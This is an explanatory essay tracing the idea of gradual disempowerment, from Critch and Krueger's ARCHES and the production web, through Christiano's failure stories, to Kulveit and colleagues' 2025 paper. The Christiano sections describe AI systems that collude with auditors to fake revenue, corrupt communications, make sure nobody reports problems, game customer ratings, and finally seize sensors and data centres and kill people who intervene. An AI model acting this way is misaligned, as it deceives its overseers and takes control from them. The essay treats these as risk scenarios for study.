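# Gradual disempowerment and earlier accounts of risk when many people delegate to many AI systems

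## What does it mean to delegate to AI, and who are the parties?

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed way humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states have always needed people to do the work, which gives people some say in how they run. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argued in January 2025 that if AI systems take over this work, human influence could gradually decline until people can't recover it.

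Others had already worried about AI that does what its users ask but still leaves people worse off as a group. Since 2020, Andrew Critch, David Krueger and others have warned that the most serious risks arise when many parties hand tasks to many AI systems that affect one another. Most of the terms used in that warning come from Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on 29 technical research directions that might help humanity avoid extinction. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger was at the Mila institute in Montreal.

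Suppose a woman who owns a hardware shop lets an AI agent, a program that takes actions for someone, set her prices. She has delegated the pricing to the agent, and she is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The agent is aligned with her if it does what she wants, which includes more than her literal instructions. If she tells it to maximise profit and it triples the price of sandbags on the morning of a flood, it has followed her instruction but done something that horrifies her. AI alignment usually means the problem of building AI systems that do what their principals want in this broader sense.

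### Four arrangements

Critch and Krueger classify cases of delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, in that order. The shop owner with her one pricing agent is a single/single case. A company can also count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough that an AI system could treat it as one person. They say that determining when a real institution meets that condition is an open research question.

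Now suppose the owner adds an agent to reorder stock and another to buy advertising. This is single/multi delegation. The pricing agent cuts the price of paint to clear the shelves. The stock agent detects a surge in paint sales and orders more, and the advertising agent spends its budget promoting what appears to be the bestseller. Each agent does its job reasonably well, but by the end of the month the owner has a storeroom full of paint that she is selling at a loss. She could think of the three as one large agent, but Critch and Krueger advise against this because it hides the work of dividing responsibilities between the agents and balancing each one's autonomy against the performance of the whole.

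If the shop again has one agent but now has three owners, the case is multi/single. The founder wants pensioners on the street to be able to afford light bulbs, her brother wants profit this quarter, and her daughter wants to win customers from the chain store. The agent has to set one price for a light bulb, but there is no longer a single owner whose wishes determine it. The three may also disagree about facts, such as whether the chain store is about to close.

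In multi/multi delegation, many people delegate to many AI systems. For example, every shop on a street and all of their wholesalers might use pricing agents, while customers use shopping agents. Each shopkeeper's agent then reacts to systems that she did not choose and cannot inspect, and those systems work for people whose interests differ from hers. People who never bought an agent are also affected by the resulting prices.

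Critch started using these labels in 2018, in a Berkeley course on the safety of advanced AI, because his students kept switching between scenarios without noticing. He describes this in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

Single/single arrangements tend not to last. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will have reasons to want a share in controlling it, or to copy it. In their account, outsiders seek a stake because the system matters to them, and its creators disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected it to work. Rival researchers who have seen what it can do will try to build their own, and the creators can make money by selling copies. For example, a vendor that sells a good pricing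 agent to one shop can also profit by selling it to a competitor.

Critch expects this to happen quickly. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog essay about the same interview, reproduces his reasoning. He argues that nobody can ship a powerful product that ignores what its customers want, so the technology will enter the economy as soon as researchers solve single/single alignment. By then, it will be too late to prepare for the multi/multi case.

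Critch and Krueger give historical examples on both sides of the question of whether people need to prepare in advance for multi/multi problems. An optimist can point out that people have often coordinated over a technology once they saw the danger. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, banned the production of CFCs 14 years after scientists found that they damage the ozone layer, though 14 years is a long time in software. The pessimistic examples are the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger attribute to competing traders' algorithms, and the First World War, in which generals did not understand how to use new weapons. They do not predict which pattern AI will follow. They claim only that it is wise to think through multi/multi problems in technical detail before society needs the answers.

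### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger name three abilities that people need in order to delegate, using the example of a chief executive, Alice, and her employee Bob. Alice has to know roughly what Bob can do, be able to explain what she wants, and have a way to revoke his building access if he starts to behave erratically. Critch and Krueger see two advantages in describing the problem in terms of human abilities. It avoids assuming that the AI system is an "agent" with a point of view, and it keeps people responsible for what they delegate.

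Comprehension is the human ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. The shop owner wants to know, before winter, how her agent will change the price of heaters in a cold snap. With three agents, she also needs to know how they affect one another, which she can't learn by studying each one alone. Adding owners creates few new problems, because an explanation that helps one owner will mostly help the others. Critch and Krueger identify only one, privacy. An owner who suspects the system of misbehaving may keep quiet if the system could learn of a proposal to switch it off, so the owners need somewhere to talk that it cannot observe.

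On the street of agents, the obstacle is ownership. Her income depends partly on the rival's agent, and he has good commercial reasons not to let her look inside it. If he allows her a few questions, she will need to choose them carefully. Critch also raised with the Future of Life Institute the question of whether a group understands a system when each member does, or only when the members can hold a productive meeting about it.

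Instruction is the ability to convey to an AI system what it should do. The sandbag example shows that this is hard even with one person and one machine. An owner with several agents has to divide the job among them, and if one agent sets up another, the new agent must still serve the owner's purpose. With several owners, a system may need to work out what they would decide if they had much more time to deliberate. This requires modelling their deliberations, which Critch and Krueger acknowledge conflicts with keeping those deliberations private. They also suggest that partners who cannot agree on values or facts may still be able to agree on a plan.

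In the multi/multi case, a system has to carry out one principal's instruction without interfering too much with everybody else. ARCHES gives the example of self-driving cars. When two of them meet, there are already four parties: the two cars and a passenger in each. Each car has to accommodate the other while protecting its own passenger well enough that the passenger keeps buying rides. With thousands of these cars on the road, the failure to worry about is a traffic jam that no passenger asked for.

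Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. Our owner, for example, can switch the agent off and go back to using the label gun. Even with one system, this can be difficult if too much depends on it. Critch and Krueger give the example of food distribution, where a shutdown might be politically impossible. With several systems, shutting them all down at once can be dangerous even if shutting down any one of them is safe, just as a hospital can manage for a day without one doctor but not without all of them. A partial shutdown may be worse than none, as when pilots keep taking off after the air traffic controllers have stopped work. It is also unclear what it means to switch off a system that has already sent its code to another machine.

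When an AI system has several owners, they have to decide who can shut it down. Requiring everyone's consent lets one reluctant owner keep a bad system running, but letting any owner act alone allows each of them to threaten a shutdown.

When many people delegate to many AI systems, a person may still be able to switch a system off but lose too much by doing so. Critch and Krueger tell a story about another small-business owner, also called Alice, who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists in search rankings, so she lets such a firm handle the layout of her blog. When she slips down the rankings, she hands over the headlines too. Eventually the firm writes every post, and she has replaced herself without anyone forcing her at any step. The same could happen to the owner of the hardware shop, who can take back the pricing at any time but would then lose customers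 to shops that reprice every hour.

Critch and Krueger want research into what they call human-compatible equilibria, roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace the person with an AI system. People may be replaced because they are too slow or make worse decisions. They may also be harder to trust in some dealings, because their minds can't be inspected the way a program's records can. ARCHES, their 2020 report, gives only one sure example of a safe role, a trivial game in which the other side checks that you are human before it pays out. This passage is the closest in the report to the later argument about gradual disempowerment, because people lose their roles through a series of sensible choices.

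### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger are concerned that humanity could lose control over the Earth. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions. The effects must be at least as significant as those of everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The change must also be one that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed to try. Altering the course of the change does not count as stopping it.

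Critch gives the example of a robot that sells very cheap solar panels door to door. If it covered every roof, it would end the need for fossil fuels and upset relations between states. The robot would be transformative but not prepotent, because people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door. He thinks humanity could probably give up electricity too, but only with great difficulty, and he regards this sort of entanglement as a major way for AI technology to become unstoppable.

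Writers on AI risk more often start from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger accept that a superintelligence could threaten human survival, but they think an AI with narrower abilities could too. A virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it, by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI technology might likewise become unstoppable through one kind of ability, such as outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, replicating very quickly, or persuading nations to cede their resources. They also note that Bostrom's arguments seem to assume an AI system that behaves roughly like a rational agent, and they prefer not to assume this. Critch also wanted a different starting point so that people would not put off the problem until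 superintelligence arrived.

ARCHES counts any collection of automated decision-making units as an "AI system", whether or not the units cooperate and whoever built them. This matters for multi/multi delegation because a whole economy of automated firms could be prepotent even if no firm in it is especially intelligent.

Prepotent AI need not be fatal, but Critch and Krueger concentrate on the kind that humanity could not survive. This leaves out a slow disaster in which people might be unable to stop the transformation of the Earth, yet could prevent their own extinction at every step and never do so. Critch and Krueger mention this possibility and say that it may be very important, but they set it aside. That omission matters when comparing their work with an argument about gradual loss.

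### Two meanings of "alignment"

ARCHES defines AI alignment as the problem of getting a system to act in line with someone else's values, whether those of one person, an organisation or all of humanity. The definition covers two rather different problems.

"Alignment" can mean a relation between an AI system and its principal, or it can concern a whole society. Critch told his interviewer, Lucas Perry, that researchers asked to write the problem down will write one utility function for the human and one for the AI, each scoring outcomes by how good they are, and discuss how to make the second match the first. Perry suggested that failures among many competing actors were alignment failures too. Critch agreed, if alignment meant that AI technology in aggregate was good for humanity in aggregate, but he thought few people used the word that way. He also thought this use would start an argument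 over whose values count, since AI that made some people rich very fast and others poor very fast would be aligned for only some of them.

Critch and Krueger organised their report around delegation because, when there are many parties, nobody has settled whether "aligned" means that each system serves its own principal or that all the systems together serve everyone. They did keep the word "misaligned" for prepotent AI that humanity could not survive, because nearly everyone can agree that extinction is bad. Critch later said he would have preferred "unsurvivable", because drawing the line at extinction is itself a value judgement.

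Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors adopted the society-wide sense of alignment in 2025 and extended it. They describe an economy, a culture or a state as aligned or misaligned with the people who live in it. It can be aligned because people deliberately steer it or because it cannot run without them. The term then describes how well an institution serves people, whether or not it uses AI.

Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment comes from mixing up these senses. One person says that solving alignment would remove the danger and another says it would not, and both can be right if the first is talking about society and the second about the pricing agent. Every agent on the street could serve its owner perfectly while the street became a worse place to live, much as drivers who all dislike exhaust fumes still drive to work. The mistake is easy to make. In *The Need for Better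 Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, the blogger admits to having assumed, without examining the idea, that solving the alignment problem would prevent an AI catastrophe, until Critch's interview changed their mind.

By 2020, Critch and Krueger had distinguished how each AI system behaves from what happens to the people living among them. Their list of hazardous social conditions already included people losing their economic role to machines and growing weaker by relying on them. This raises the question of whether the 2025 argument just restates the multi/multi worry.

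## What did earlier writers say would go wrong among many parties?

Some writers had already described economies that drift away from people when Critch and Krueger published their report. The accounts from 2016 to 2024 largely agree on what would happen but disagree about the cause, and so about what would need fixing.

### An economy with no people in it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave an early account of this risk in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) on Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but the people involved have other reasons for taking part. The inventor believes technology improves human life, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice.

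The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change raises profits. Later, an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing by today's measures, with new mines, railways and factories, while serving no human purpose.

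Alexander had doubts about that last step. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to companies that sell to people, so every supply chain should end with a consumer. Nobody has a reason to pay for a chain that doesn't, but one might still form by accident. A steel company and a mining-robot company might pay each other in steel and robots, and keep trading and expanding without any other customer. Or there might be a hundred companies between a mine and a consumer, each slightly out of line with what the next one wants, until the errors add up. His one real example is a small one, in which two bidding algorithms accidentally pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He admitted that he didn't understand economics well enough to say whether a whole economy could end up trading only with itself like this.

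People might do well out of such an economy for a while, especially if governments gave every citizen some shares. Alexander worried about regulation, because companies already look for loopholes in rules that cost them money, and he expected automated companies to be much better at finding them. He did not think this was the most likely future, because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

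### Getting what we can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a different cause. Machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", he argued, and this could cause a slow catastrophe. He thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious AI system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

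The hardware shop's agent can learn from every sale and customer rating, but nobody records whether the shelf it recommended is still on the wall five years later. At first the agent earns higher ratings by recommending better shelves. As it becomes more capable, it finds other ways to raise them, such as asking for a rating before the customer has put the shelf up. The ratings keep improving even after they no longer measure the quality of the shelves. In a society where companies and governments all base their decisions on such numbers, people could lose track of what they wanted while every indicator rose.

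The second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Systems that try to gain power and increase their numbers tend to succeed, so if developers produce some, even by accident, and fail to weed them out, those systems will spread and eventually come into conflict with people.

Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, complained that its wording led readers to imagine an ending without robot armies. He thought AI systems would by then control any effective army. Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it held the last chances to avoid disaster, though it might be short. Shulman also doubted that a society could stay partly in control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse the damage, while those who no longer could would go on to lose almost everything.

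Christiano described what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. He thought people would more likely than not solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. His argument doesn't require many parties, since a single owner with a single agent can also optimize for the wrong metric.

### Side effects that nobody owns

ARCHES treats the number of parties as a danger in itself. According to the multiplicity thesis, a powerful system soon has more owners and more copies. Critch and Krueger therefore consider what the systems might do together, including things no developer intended.

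Critch and Krueger describe a scenario in which one group deploys an AI system that manages the development of other machine-learning systems online, and that would be unstoppable if it had one more ability. Around the same time, a second group releases an open-source algorithm. The system finds the algorithm and uses it to gain the missing ability. Neither group set out to build an unstoppable system, so neither took precautions against one. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interests and the danger comes from the total. They warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" made up of public algorithms and hardware that are harmless until someone or something combines them.

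AI systems can cause harm by coordinating badly. A fleet of them might produce too much waste or use too much energy, even if they all work for one owner. They can also coordinate too well, for instance by bargaining as a bloc with governments. If two sides send AI systems to fight each other, the war could make the environment uninhabitable.

In the scenario closest to Alexander's, idealists set up autonomous corporations, companies that run without people, to make finance or supply chains more efficient and transparent. Other autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the first ones with raw materials. At some point a group of them may be able to sustain and expand an economy without human help. People could then no longer influence the corporations by choosing whether to work for them or buy from them, because they would have nothing the corporations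 need. Critch and Krueger say this could make the machine economy prepotent.

They use what they call the human fragility argument to explain how losing influence could lead to people dying. People need oxygen, drinkable water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill people without stopping the machines. The leading corporations' waste and use of resources would be dangerous by default, unless the corporations agreed to protect the environment and provide something like social assistance for reasons other than what people could produce.

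The weakest part of Critch and Krueger's argument is their comparison of a world changed by an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But a machine economy would grow out of one that keeps billions of people alive, and it would have to gradually undo those conditions to make Earth uninhabitable. They partly answer this objection by arguing that many kinds of change would be fatal if they went on long enough. How likely that is depends on how much care people take, and Critch and Krueger don't estimate it.

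In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch made the stronger claim that existential risk was most likely to come from externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction) among competing AI systems and their owners. Companies have much less commercial reason to fix an AI product that harms outsiders than one that disobeys its buyers. He also pointed out that people usually think of safety as preventing sudden events, such as car crashes, but an industry can ruin the planet over many years without any such event.

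### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) turned this concern into a set of stories. In the main one, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. An assistant studies a company's cash flow, working methods and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can manage their staff directly and even settle some disputes between them.

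The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that keep people in these jobs fall behind. The most automated companies can negotiate and complete deals faster than the rest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They work in materials, property, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, using robots that can build almost anything given a site, materials, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together these companies form a production web that can operate without input from other companies.

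One company in the web then develops an assistant for engineers, which can also improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most companies in the web. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its industry. Its true objective is a large network of numerical parameters that nobody can read, tuned in the software's early days to produce good business results. For now this hardly seems to matter, because the companies sell people many goods at very low prices.

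In Critch's scenario, banks are now too slow for companies that trade at this speed, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators then lose their records of what the companies are doing. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. A lawsuit wouldn't help, because American competition law, as Critch describes it, relies on a consumer welfare standard, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

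Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. Since the companies no longer need to keep people happy, less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

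This story depends mainly on two steps: governments fail to act while they still can, and the companies' indifference becomes lethal. Critch addresses the first step in another version of the story. Banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must follow them or lose importance. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. For the second step, Critch uses much the same reasoning as the human fragility argument, and it has the same weakness.

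### Why replacing one agent does not stop it

Critch also tells a version of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers. A coding assistant spreads first, and a company in the web later uses it to develop software that makes management decisions. This version ends the same way, and Critch calls a process that reaches the same ending despite such changes a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP.

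His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front, who choose the route, can change places with the people following them without changing where the group has dinner. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from that restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

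Critch thinks a robust process probably contains a control loop, which corrects departures from its course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the production web, the loop is competition. Suppose one construction company switches off its management software and hires its managers back. It now takes a week to agree a contract that its rivals agree in an hour, and its customers leave. The company then brings the software back or shrinks. Either way, automated companies soon do as much of the industry's work as before, without anyone needing to plan or want it.

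Another of Critch's stories makes the same point in a military setting rather than an economic one. Two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In another, officials watch the screens under public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and everyone dies. Having people make the final decision doesn't help because the officials follow the same policy as the machines. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would make the accident less likely, but the countries would still be deterring each other with threats of annihilation.

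The end of the production web can be described as a disaster to which many agents contributed and for which none was mainly responsible, or as the result of competitive pressure gradually pushing people out. Critch regards both descriptions as correct, and compares them to chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against people being marginalised or killed, while the second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and making dealings between companies more cooperative. He thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary, though he concedes that nobody has worked out what a tolerable level would be in any given industry.

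A RAAP can also be good. Critch approves of Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition among providers of regulation, which might keep up with fast-moving technology better than a single agency could.

One commenter who praised the post thought it assumed too much efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes punish a company for automating. This is a serious objection to how quickly the post's story unfolds. Critch's argument requires only that automated companies win eventually, but a delay of decades would give legislators and voters time to change the rules. Another commenter thought the post drew attention away from what individual AI agents try to do, which they saw as the larger problem.

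### Two firms and their advisers

Competition can lead to a result that nobody wants. In this example, two insurers, A and B, use AI systems to settle claims and employ people to review the systems' decisions. Each insurer can keep or drop this human review. If only one drops it, that insurer settles claims faster and takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, and both pay for mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. The table gives their yearly profits in millions.

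| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| A drops review | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

The head of insurer A asks her AI adviser what to do. The adviser is honest, and its only goal is the same as hers, to maximize A's profit. It can't control B, so it considers both of B's options. If B keeps human review, A earns 10 by keeping it and 12 by dropping it. If B drops human review, A earns 6 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. A earns more by dropping it in both cases, so the adviser recommends that.

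B's adviser does the same arithmetic and gives the same advice. Both insurers drop human review and earn 7 each, although they could have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither adviser made a mistake. If A's head overrules her adviser and brings the reviewers back, A's profit falls from 7 to 6 and B's rises from 7 to 12. If the shareholders then dismiss her, her successor faces the same payoffs. A promise between the two insurers won't help unless somebody can enforce it, because each would still earn more by breaking it. This is a bargaining failure because both insurers would prefer the outcome in the top left corner of the table but have no binding agreement to keep them there.

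Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose a regulator fines any insurer 3 million for dropping human review. If its rival keeps human review, an insurer now earns 9 million by dropping it and 10 million by keeping it. If its rival has dropped it, the insurer earns 4 million by dropping it too and 6 million by keeping it. The same two advisers, with the same loyalties, now recommend keeping human review.

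Real insurers also compete year after year. Two companies that can observe each other might both keep human review because each expects the other to retaliate if it stops. That is harder to sustain in an industry with hundreds of companies, where any newcomer can start without reviewers. The table also leaves out customers. If an AI system wrongly refuses to pay for someone's burnt-down house, the loss appears in the table only if it costs an insurer money.

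### A similar world with a different culprit

Critch's post reminded Christiano of a story he had written a few months earlier, which he then published as *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021). It too has automated factories that mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human chief executives who get their talking points from AI assistants. But in Christiano's story, the disaster happens because of what the AI systems are trying to do.

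Machine learning first takes over factories, shipping, construction and investment, and investors put in large sums. Eventually people can no longer judge a factory design by looking at it, so they judge it by its results. They can see that the company pays its shareholders, that customers like the product and that American cities survive in simulated wars.

Some of these results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything there appears fine. People respond sensibly to each case. They penalise AI systems for frauds that come to light later, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that interfering with one shows up on a hundred others.

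These measures work for years, but they train the systems to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. Preventing reports is the same as preventing problems only as long as people can check for themselves. As AI systems come to design and build the cameras, communications and factories, people lose the ability to check. They can take a factory apart and still not know whether it makes widgets or weapons. Some AI auditors tell them that all is well, while others, trained to be more suspicious, always say that something is wrong but can't explain it in terms a person would understand.

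People could still shut everything down at this stage, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People also have beautiful houses and are healthier than ever. Then the machines take over the sensors and seize the data centres. They replace the training data with images of perfect news, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

In this story too, competition keeps the United States from slowing down without China and leads people to reject any regulation that would make their country less competitive. But Christiano traces the catastrophe to AI systems that pursue good reports instead of good outcomes. If the auditors had tried to tell people what the factories were making, people would have had a warning they could use. The insurers' advisers in the earlier example were honest, and the reviewers still lost their jobs. Christiano and Critch disagreed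 about how much of the danger would remain if every AI system served its user as faithfully as those advisers.

Christiano did not present the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It covers about three years, starting when the world becomes strange, which felt rather fast to him. He would find a much slower transition far less frightening, since people would have time to solve problems as they arose. He also suspected that a real society might do worse much sooner, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere while people argued about whom to blame.

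### Nobody to hold responsible

Critch discussed the production web again in *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*, a 2023 paper with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They classify risks by accountability, asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people are acting together and whether they intend it. The production web illustrates what they call diffusion of responsibility, in which many people create or use the technology and no one in particular is accountable for the result.

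ARCHES had already separated disasters with one responsible development team from those without one. Critch and Russell apply this distinction to society-wide harm, including harm short of extinction. The events of the production web stay much the same, but the classification makes a practical difficulty clearer. Courts and regulators usually look for someone who caused the damage, but every company in the production web can truthfully reply that it sold useful goods at low prices and that its rivals would have done the same in its place.

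By October 2024, Critch was calling this route to extinction "industrial dehumanisation", meaning that industries gradually stop needing people and stop providing for them. He thought it probable enough to shape his career, and gave it as a reason for working on AI in health care, an industry that exists to keep people alive. That probability is his personal judgement; the stories describe how such an extinction could happen but give no way to calculate how likely it is.

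## What does the gradual disempowerment argument claim?

In Critch's production web, companies stop needing people and eventually stop providing for them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much the same could happen to governments and cultures. They first ask why governments and cultures have served people fairly well until now, because AI might remove the reason. They presented a version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

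The paper makes six claims about societal systems, the large structures that people shape and that shape people's lives in turn.

| | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, governments and other societal systems mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. | Empirical |
| 2 | People keep these systems aligned in two ways: by steering them on purpose, and by supplying the labour and thought that the systems run on. | Empirical |
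| 3 | If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people will lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want. | Prediction |
| 4 | Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Prediction that starts from a present fact |
| 5 | The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others. | Partly empirical |
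| 6 | If the systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to stay alive. | Prediction |

There is fairly good evidence that societies have served people. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that societies wage wars and pollute, but points out that there are now far more people, and that they are richer and live longer. It is harder to show that this happened because societies needed people, because science or a change in moral attitudes might have brought many of the same gains.

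The predictions also differ in how easy they are to accept. Someone who doubts that AI will ever replace most workers can still accept that people would lose influence if it did. The last claim is the most open to doubt, because it depends on most of the others and also requires that having little influence would leave people unable to feed themselves.

### Steering a system and being needed by it

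Suppose a company runs a copper mine in a remote valley where nearly everyone is a miner. The miners strike for a clinic, and the company builds one. This is explicit alignment, in which people steer a societal system on purpose, as they also do by voting and boycotting.

The company also repairs the road, because miners need it to reach the pit, and pays for a school, because it will need engineers in 15 years. Nobody had to demand either. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, in which a system serves people because it cannot run without their labour, thought or consent.

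Now the company buys machines that dig without miners. The school and the road to the village no longer help the business. The miners can still go on strike, but a strike now costs the company nothing. The paper predicts that both kinds of alignment will weaken together, because many of the ways people deliberately steer a system work only if they can withhold something it needs.

People tend not to notice implicit alignment because they have never lived without it. A company that has always needed miners has never had to decide how to treat people it doesn't need. The villagers may credit the school to the owner's generosity or to a law about education, and they may be partly right. The claim is also hard to test, because no country has run its economy without workers. The nearest comparisons, such as states that live on oil revenue, are imperfect.

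The argument claims that being needed limits how badly people can be treated, since even a cruel employer has to keep most of the workforce alive. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an August 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Being needed has never guaranteed decent treatment, as plantation owners needed the people they enslaved.

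### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of GDP and workers receive around 60% of national income. Because consumers do most of the spending, most companies earn their money by selling things that people want, or by supplying other companies that do. Most households pay for what they buy out of wages, so people's power as consumers rests largely on their jobs. Without wages or some other income to replace them, people would have much less say in what companies make.

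The paper describes labour's share of income as stable. The series it cites, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* in the FRED database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stood at 63 or 64% in the early 1950s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures the share differently and gets a lower number, put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that this was the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share had been falling for decades before AI could have had much effect on it. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker trade unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent influence.

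Earlier machines put people out of work but left plenty of work that only people could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do the new jobs too. An economist might reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines are better at every task, there are only so many machines, so it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Duvenaud answers that involving a slow and unreliable person in a fast automated process may cost more than the person's work is worth. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the remaining work would pay enough to live on.

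The paper describes four pressures on companies to adopt AI. One is competition, which also drives the production web. In an example from CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a hammer manufacturer doesn't want to lay off her workers, but once a competitor buys robots, she has to buy them too or go out of business.

The scalability of AI matters even to a company without rivals. A hospital can add another copy of a diagnostic program by paying for more computing power, but to add a surgeon it has to find someone who has trained for many years. An improvement to the program can also reach every copy at once, while each surgeon has to learn a new technique separately.

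Governance gaps arise because companies can adopt AI faster than governments can write rules for it. A bank may reorganise itself around software before a legislature decides how many loan officers it must employ. If a rule requires a person to approve each loan, one employee may end up approving four hundred an hour, without time to review them properly. Duvenaud expects politicians to repeatedly promise human oversight and then find that it works too badly to carry out, frustrating the people who voted for it.

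The last pressure is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace those skills. A student who expects software to read X-rays within ten years has little reason to spend most of that time learning to do it. If enough students make the same choice, the medical school closes the course, and a few years later hospitals can't find radiologists and buy the software. This can happen even if the software has improved more slowly than the students expected and is still worse than a radiologist.

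In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the paper for leaving out how people interpret AI and what they expect of it. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. The paper does discuss one such expectation, anticipatory disinvestment. His criticism is stronger for expectations that lead people to resist AI. The same forecast that discourages a student from studying radiology might lead radiologists to organise against the software, and the paper covers that much less.

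Wiblin objected to Duvenaud that if people own all the AI systems, they will receive all the profits and should be richer than ever. Duvenaud agreed that arrangements to secure this would be a good idea, but doubted that ownership would be enough. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see the new industries growing, yet most of the new wealth went to others. People who own a vast machine economy but neither run nor understand it might likewise find that others stop respecting their property rights. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share forever.

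Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, and may be much richer than today, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

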